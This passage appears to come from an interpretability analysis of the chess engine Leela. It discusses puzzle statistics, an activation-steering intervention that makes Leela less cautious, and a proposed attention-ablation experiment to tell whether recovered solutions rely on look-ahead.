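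The types of moves fit this account. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles and the correct move gives check in 76.9%, but Leela chooses a quiet move in 68.3%. The solution ends in checkmate in 45.6% of the puzzles, and about half of those are mates in two, which take only three moves counting both sides. Any look-ahead Leela has is not reliable enough to guarantee the right move even at that depth.

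Their main causal evidence comes from adding a fixed vector to Leela's activations at layer 13 to make it give less weight to the opponent's threats. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela then solved 519 that it had previously failed, and failed 129 that it had previously solved. It also solved 62.4% of the puzzles in that set that only a middle layer had solved before.

With the same intervention, Leela also solved 34.4% of the puzzles it had not solved at any layer, where there was no earlier correct answer to recover. Puzzles often reward sacrifices and checks, so making Leela less cautious should help even when it hasn't calculated the line. The higher rate in the first group still suggests that an earlier solution helps, but those puzzles may also be easier or closer to the point where Leela's preferred move changes.

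Combining steering with the attention experiment would separate these explanations. A researcher could steer Leela on the overridden puzzles, first with its attention intact and then after cutting the connection from the third move's square to the first move's square in L12H12, L12H17 and L13H3. If the cut prevented many of the recoveries, and cutting equally strong connections elsewhere did not, the recovered moves would depend on information about the later move. If steering recovered nearly as many puzzles with the connections cut, most of the improvement would come from a stronger tendency to attack.
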